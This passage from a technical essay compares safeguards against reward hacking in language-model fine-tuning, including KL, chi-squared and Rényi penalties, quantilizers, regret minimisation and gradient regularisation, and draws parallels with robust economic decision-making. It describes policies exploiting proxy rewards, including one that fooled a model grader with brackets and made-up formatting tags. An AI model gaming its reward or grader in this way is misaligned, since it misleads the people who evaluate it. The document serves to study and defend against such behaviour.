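Extreme outcomes are also harder for an agent to exploit when they depend on chance. The proof for language models assumes that each text has a fixed average score, so a policy can pick out the texts with extreme scores. A trading agent can choose which shares to buy, but it cannot choose to buy only when the price will later soar. If every available trade has a modest expected profit, no policy can have an enormous expected profit, even if the trades have heavy-tailed outcomes. The danger comes from actions whose expected proxy reward is extreme, such as exploiting an accounting error in the trading software. Lucky outcomes can still disrupt training, because a single windfall may dominate the average that the algorithm uses to calculate its next update.

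### The economists' infinite worst case

The same mathematics applies in economics with the sign reversed. The multiplier value V(θ) = −θ log E[exp(−u/θ)] is finite only if the expectation is. If losses are heavy-tailed under the reference model, the expectation is infinite for every θ, so V(θ) is minus infinity and the robust problem fails. In the earlier example with normal shocks and quadratic losses, it failed only when θ was 1 or lower.

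*Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) proves the corresponding result for constraint preferences. If a portfolio's loss has no finite exponential moment, its worst-case expected loss is infinite for every positive entropy budget.

The power-law example shows why a small budget does not help. Suppose the reference model gives a loss above t a probability of 1/t², so the expected loss is 2. A rival model that makes this probability 1/t has an infinite expected loss, but its relative entropy from the reference is 0.31 nats. Mixing 1% of the rival with 99% of the reference still gives an infinite expected loss, with a relative entropy of at most 0.0031 nats. Shrinking the rival's share further brings the relative entropy as close to zero as desired, and the expected loss stays infinite as long as the share is positive.

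Financial models often have tails of this kind. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, show that the problem affects every common distribution with a tail heavier than exponential, including the lognormal, a standard model of losses in insurance and banking regulation. Every KL ball around such a distribution, however small, contains models with an infinite mean. They consider relative entropy well suited to light-tailed references. A ball around an exponential distribution can contain models with much heavier tails, but they all have a finite mean.

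Glasserman and Xu (2014) developed a method for finding the worst error in a financial risk estimate under a limit on relative entropy. Kruse and colleagues recount that Glasserman and Xu proposed a family of divergences based on powers of the density ratio for heavy-tailed reference models. When the ratio is squared, a set around the 1/t² model contains power laws with heavier tails, but only those with a finite mean.

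The replacement can be too restrictive in other cases. Such sets contain no power laws when the reference is lognormal, so an economist who fears that losses really follow a power law would have excluded that possibility in advance. Data can rarely show whether the fear is justified, because extreme losses are scarce. Kruse and colleagues construct intermediate divergences that allow some power laws and keep the worst case finite. The economist must then state how heavy a tail is believable, which a KL budget appears to make unnecessary.

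A heavy tail therefore makes the economist too cautious, but it leads the anchored policy to take too much risk. The economist notices the problem because the robust calculation has no finite answer. The developer of an anchored policy may see only a high reward and a small divergence, which both look like good results.

As the earlier gamble showed, an anchor also does not protect against underestimating the risk of an action. Suppose an agent's reference policy always makes a certain purchase. The developer believes the probability that the loss exceeds t is 1/t², but the true probability is 1/t. The expected loss is then infinite, but an agent that copies the reference has zero divergence from it, so no divergence budget or penalty would discourage the purchase.

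## Choosing another safeguard when the anchor fails a test

A developer whose anchor fails one of these tests can change the penalty, the reward or the reference policy, depending on the failure. A penalty that limits extreme scores won't correct a reference policy that behaves badly. If the score is heavy-tailed, optimising it will still be unsafe even after the developer improves the reference.

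### Penalties that hold up under heavy tails

KL divergence fails with heavy-tailed scores because it grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio. Let w(y) = π(y)/π0(y) be that ratio for response y. Chi-squared divergence uses its square:

D = ½ E₀[(w − 1)²]

Some researchers leave out the ½. Let m be the average score under the reference and σ the standard deviation. Since w averages to 1 under the reference, the policy raises the average score by E₀[(w − 1)(r − m)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

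σ√(2D)

The KL limit for normally distributed scores has the same form as the chi-squared limit. But the chi-squared limit holds for any scores with finite variance, while a KL limit requires E₀[exp(r/β)] to be finite for some β.

The Rényi divergence of order α, log E₀[w^α]/(α − 1), approaches KL divergence as α falls to 1. As α grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio, so limiting it amounts to capping that ratio. For α above 1, a limit on the divergence gives a finite bound on E₀[w|r|], by Hölder's inequality, if E₀[|r|^k] is finite for k = α/(α − 1). This k is 2 at order 2, as for chi-squared, 1.5 at order 3, and close to 1 at high orders.

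A cap on the density ratio requires the weakest assumption about scores. If the density ratio w never exceeds C and the score r is never negative, then E₀[w r] is at most C × E₀[r], so E₀[w r] is finite whenever the mean score under the reference model is finite.

Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy under a Rényi budget. It gives zero probability to every response whose score r is below a threshold t, and gives the others a density ratio proportional to (r − t) raised to the power 1/(α − 1).

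| Limit on the policy | How the best policy's density ratio grows with the score | What the scores need for a finite limit |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Exponentially | A finite exponential moment |
| Chi-squared divergence | In a straight line above t | A finite variance |
| Rényi divergence of order 3 | As a square root above t | A finite average of \|r\|^1.5 |
| Cap on the density ratio | Not at all above t | A finite mean |

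In the earlier power-law example, the chance of a score above t was 1/t², and three policies each raised the mean score by 20. The other measures rate those policies very differently:

| Threshold | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Rényi divergence of order 3 (nats) | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.082 | 50 | 6.9 | 10 thousand |
| 1 million | 0.00015 | 50 | 10.4 | 10 million |
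| 1 billion | 0.00000022 | 50 | 13.8 | 10 billion |

KL divergence falls towards zero as the policy relies on rarer and more extreme scores. Chi-squared divergence stays the same, and the last two measures rise.

The scores in this example have infinite variance, so the chi-squared limit does not strictly apply. A policy that spreads its extra probability over many thresholds can raise the mean by any amount. But with a chi-squared divergence of 0.5, raising it by 20 would take scores of up to about 10⁸⁸, which no real reward model gives. The order-3 limit applies because the average of r^1.5 is finite, at 4. A budget of 0.1 nats of order-3 divergence keeps the mean score below 2.7, up from 2 under the reference.

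### Chi-squared penalties and rare responses

A stronger penalty can also help when all scores are bounded. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) study a reward learned from a fixed set of human comparisons between the reference's responses. They argue that KL divergence is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting the learned reward's errors on responses that rarely appear in the comparisons.

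With scores between 0 and 1, the best KL-anchored policy can make a response up to exp(1/β) times as likely as it is under the reference model. Huang and colleagues propose a penalty that adds chi-squared divergence to KL divergence, which lowers this limit to 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.05, the limit is about 485 million with KL alone and 21 with the combined penalty.

Their main argument is about how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from the reference to the trained policy. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores on the reference's responses. Cauchy–Schwarz again bounds the average absolute error on the policy's responses, this time by ε√(1 + 2D), which is 0.3 when ε is 0.1 and D is 4. KL divergence gives no such bound, because a policy can concentrate on a few badly scored responses with only a small increase in KL.

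A developer still has to estimate ε. In the three-answer example, where the proxy overstates the strange answer by 105, ε is 3.3. But if the graded responses happen not to include the strange answer, the estimate will be zero.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses. The reference model gives a safe response worth 0.5 half the time, two rare responses 0.05% of the time each, and a worthless response the rest of the time. One of the rare responses is worth 1 and the other is worth nothing. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears, and the reward model may then confuse the two. If it does, the KL-anchored policy at β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time. The policy with the added chi-squared penalty gives it 0.5% of the time and gives the safe response 99% of the time.

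The KL anchor does much better with a larger coefficient. At β = 0.15, its policy gives the safe response 94% of the time. In an example this small, the KL anchor's main problem is therefore that it is sensitive to the choice of β. Huang and colleagues prove that the difference matters more with more data, because even with the best β, the KL method approaches the safe response's value far more slowly.

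The new penalty is easy to add to Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The developer only has to change log w to w + log w in one line of code. The resulting policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well, provided that rewards are bounded, people's choices follow a standard statistical model, and the network can represent the best policy. The best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know.

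The drawback is slower improvement where the reference model is weak. At β = 0.05, if the reference produces a correct proof once in a million attempts, the policy can produce it at most 21 times in a million, however high its score.

### Rényi penalties in training

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with artificially heavy tails, Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 prevented the collapse that occurred under the KL penalty. The independent reward model's score typically rose and then levelled off. The team trained the open language model Qwen2.5-1.5B for up to 1,500 steps and tested it every ten steps on 128 held-out prompts. They saw the same pattern when they thickened the tails by adding random noise instead of raising the scores to a power, so the power transformation alone is less likely to explain the result.

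But the experiment used β = 1 for every order. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger anchor. A KL run with a higher β might have avoided the collapse too. The experiment shows that Rényi penalties can prevent the collapse, but not how much of the benefit comes from their treatment of large density ratios.

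Zhang and colleagues also prove a finite limit on the rise in reward, assuming that the chance of a score above t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), for some positive θ and a suitable scale. This assumption allows many heavy tails but excludes power laws, for which a developer would have to rely on Hölder's inequality.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a decision rule, the quantilizer, that caps the density ratio directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might describe what a person would do. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the top 1%, so it never makes an action more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

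A quantilizer with a cap of 100 can make an event at most 100 times as likely as it is under the reference model. A one-in-a-million event therefore rises to at most one in ten thousand, however high its score. The cap also limits the quantilizer's KL divergence to log 100, or about 4.6 nats. But a policy constrained only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats can raise the same event's probability to 38%.

The cap also limits harms that the score omits. If an action's hidden harm is never negative, the quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 100 times the base distribution's. Taylor proved that no other rule offers a better guarantee to someone who knows only the average hidden harm under the base distribution. A policy that made some action 200 times as likely would have 200 times the expected hidden harm if all of that harm came from that action.

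The three-answer example compares the options, with β = 1 for both penalties. The chi-squared row uses that penalty alone:

| Policy | Detailed answers | Strange answers | Reward if the proxy is right | Reward if the strange answer is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | −0.001 |
| KL penalty | 20% | 11% | 0.77 | −11 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 19% | 0.6% | 0.22 | −0.40 |
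| Quantilizer, cap of 10 | 99% | 1% | 1.04 | −0.01 |
| Quantilizer, cap of 100 | 90% | 10% | 1.40 | −9.1 |

The quantilizer with a cap of 10 does better than the KL-anchored policy whether or not the proxy is right. With a cap of 100, it gives the strange answer almost as often as the KL-anchored policy. A cap is therefore useful only if it is small compared with one over the disaster's probability under the reference model.

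The assumption about hidden costs also matters. If the plain answer's true value were 10, the reference would earn 9.1, but the quantilizer with a cap of 10 would earn only 1.04 because the quantilizer never gives that answer. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilizers lose their guarantee when the value missing from the score has no upper or lower limit. In that case, only imitating the demonstrations has a guarantee. If the missing value has a lower limit but no upper limit, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than quantilization.

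Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, a hopping robot was meant to move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the score in every task, and the quantilizers achieved more of what the designer wanted. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two tasks, and only the one that copied the top 1% of hopping demonstrations was clearly better. The guarantee applied to only one task, a pinball game, and plain imitation did better there.

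MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Caps on individual actions also multiply, so with a cap of 100 per action, a sequence of ten actions can become 10²⁰ times as likely as under the reference model. A developer therefore has to apply the cap to whole episodes, which makes it hard to sample the top fraction. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training a quantilizer an open problem. For single responses, best-of-n already gives a cap of n without any training, but it requires generating n responses for every one the user sees.

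### Putting the adversary on the reward

These limits reduce the harm a wrong score can do, but the policy is still optimized for that score. An economist who doubted the reward would model an adversary who can change it. Wang and colleagues do this instead of using a KL penalty, which they call a last-resort hedge because it does not repair the proxy reward.

Brekelmans and colleagues showed that a KL penalty already amounts to a worst case over a set of reward errors, and that set depends on how often the reference model gives each response. Wang and colleagues also use a worst case, but over a different set, in which the absolute errors for a prompt add up to at most δ. They also change the adversary's objective.

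Suppose three responses have proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2. A standard robust method maximises the worst-case reward. In the worst case, the adversary subtracts all 2 points from the response the policy gives most often, so the policy should maximise its expected score minus 2 times its highest probability. The best policy gives each of the first two responses half the time.

Regret is the difference between what a policy earns and what the best policy would have earned under the same reward. An adversary that maximises regret can raise the score of a response that the policy neglects. The worst-case regret is

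δ + max over i: [r(i) − δπ(i)] − Σ π(i) r(i)

where i runs over the responses. The policy that minimises it gives the first response 75% of the time and the second 25%. Its worst-case regret is 0.75, compared with 1 for always giving the first response and 1.5 for the even split.

The even split ignores the fact that the proxy ranks the first response above the second. Minimising regret uses this ranking while still hedging between responses with similar scores. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks every response correctly, even if the sizes of its scores are wrong, the regret method gets at least as much true reward as the worst-case method. The theorem does not cover cases where the proxy wrongly ranks a strange response first.

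During training, the method gives a bonus to responses that score well but have a low probability under the current policy, which takes little extra computation. It reached the highest peak score in the earlier comparison, 1.43, while the worst-case method reached 0.79 and two ways of combining several reward models reached 0.94 and 1.00. These experiments used a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

These runs don't show how the method compares with a well-tuned KL anchor, because the training objective had no KL penalty. At its peak the policy was 32 nats from its starting point. A policy that far away could always give a response that the starting policy gives once in 10¹⁴ attempts. The developer also needs a better judge than the proxy to set δ and the other parameters.

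A KL-anchored policy returns to the reference as β grows, but the exact solution of the regret problem approaches equal probability for every possible response as δ grows. Nearly all possible texts are gibberish, so a developer who is very unsure of the reward can't simply make δ very large.

### Reaching outside the support

Wang and colleagues define their set of rewards with Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each amount of probability by how far it has to move. Unlike KL divergence, it can stay finite when probability moves to an outcome that the reference rules out. Because only the average reward matters for choosing a policy, their set reduces to the limit on total error.

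For an economist, a Wasserstein budget adds protection against outcomes to which the model gives zero probability. Suppose a bank's model says that growth will be either 0% or 2%. An adversary with a Wasserstein budget of 0.5 percentage points can move a tenth of the probability from 0% growth to −5%. Someone must still include −5% growth on the scale, so the set excludes events that nobody has thought of.

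Limiting a policy by Wasserstein distance has the opposite effect, because it permits actions that the reference never takes. If distance is the number of words changed, a medical assistant could replace "5 mg" with "50 mg" in every answer and still be close to the reference. In Wang and colleagues' method, the Wasserstein limit applies to errors in the reward, not to the policy.

### Anchoring to several references

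A developer who doubts the reference can anchor to several at once, much as economists use several structured models. The way of combining them matters. Suppose one reference takes an action 10% of the time and another takes it once in a million. The penalty for always taking it is:

| Rule for combining the two references | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Use the nearer reference | 2.3 |
| Average the probabilities, then measure | 3.0 |
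| Measure each, then average the divergences | 8.1 |
| Use the farther reference | 13.8 |

Economists penalize their adversary for the distance between its chosen model and the nearest structured model. This gives the adversary more freedom, so the decision is better protected. Penalizing an AI policy for its distance from the nearest of several reference models also gives the policy more freedom, but this weakens the protection, because the policy can take an action with little penalty if any one reference gives that action too much probability.

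Averaging the divergences is stricter. It has the same effect as anchoring to a single reference whose probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the originals, so it rules out any action that even one reference never takes. Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator similarly uses the lowest probability.

The stricter rules also block useful actions that only one reference has learned. Each added reference must compute probabilities for every response during training. Models trained on the same data may also share the same faults.

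### Resets and gradient regularisation

Resetting the reference to the current policy helps when the original reference is trustworthy but too weak. In theory, repeated resets only loosen the anchor, as a lower β would, but Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resets did better than any fixed β they tried. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a stronger reward model as the judge. With resets, a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78% of the time, compared with 62% under a fixed KL anchor. Two other models also improved, while a fourth stayed at about 82%.

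Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the path training takes. After the reward stops rising in each round, further training moves the policy to a flatter region, where small changes to the network's parameters hardly affect the score. The reward model was also more accurate there. They reason that if true quality changes gradually, and two nearly identical responses receive very different scores, at least one score must be wrong.

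This led them to penalise steepness directly. Gradient regularisation subtracts from the objective a multiple of the squared length of its gradient, which measures how fast the score changes with the parameters. It can replace the KL penalty altogether:

| Task and model size | No safeguard | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 3 billion parameters (win rate) | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
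| School mathematics checked by program, 1.5 billion (accuracy) | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| School mathematics graded by a language model, 1.5 billion (accuracy) | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because the researchers could check the true answers. In similar runs with a smaller model and no safeguard, the policy fooled the grader by adding brackets and made-up formatting tags. In the first row, the same language model supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the evaluation would not reveal a flaw in its judgement.

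The extra computation is small. In one experiment, each policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. The theoretical support is weaker than the experimental results, because the theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and text generation has neither.

Ackermann and colleagues also warn that gradient regularisation may favour a region that is flat but wrong. If a reward model consistently overrates long answers, for example, small changes to an answer won't reveal the error. Gradient regularisation also doesn't limit how far the policy moves from the reference. Over many rounds, resets don't limit this either, so neither method suits a developer who relies on the original reference to rule out dangerous actions.

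### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Failure | Remedy | Main cost or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme scores dominate the average | Chi-squared or higher-order Rényi penalty | Rare but good responses stay rare; the scores need a finite variance or lower moment |
| A rare disaster becomes common | Cap on the density ratio over whole episodes | Many samples per response; the cap must be small compared with the disaster's rarity |
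| The proxy ranks responses well but gets the sizes wrong | Minimise worst-case regret | A better judge to set δ; no limit on distance from the reference |
| The policy exploits narrow quirks in the score | Gradient regularisation | Slightly slower updates; no help with broad, consistent errors |
| The reference allows dangerous actions because it is unsure | Average the divergences from several references, or use a pessimistic imitator | More models or human help; the models may share faults |
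| The reference is safe but too weak | Periodic resets | More training; a weaker tie to the original |
| Familiar actions lead to unfamiliar situations | Penalty on the states the policy visits | The developer must define the states and estimate how often they occur |
| The probabilities of outcomes are wrong | The economists' adversary, applied to those probabilities | A model of outcomes and a choice of θ; more cautious decisions |
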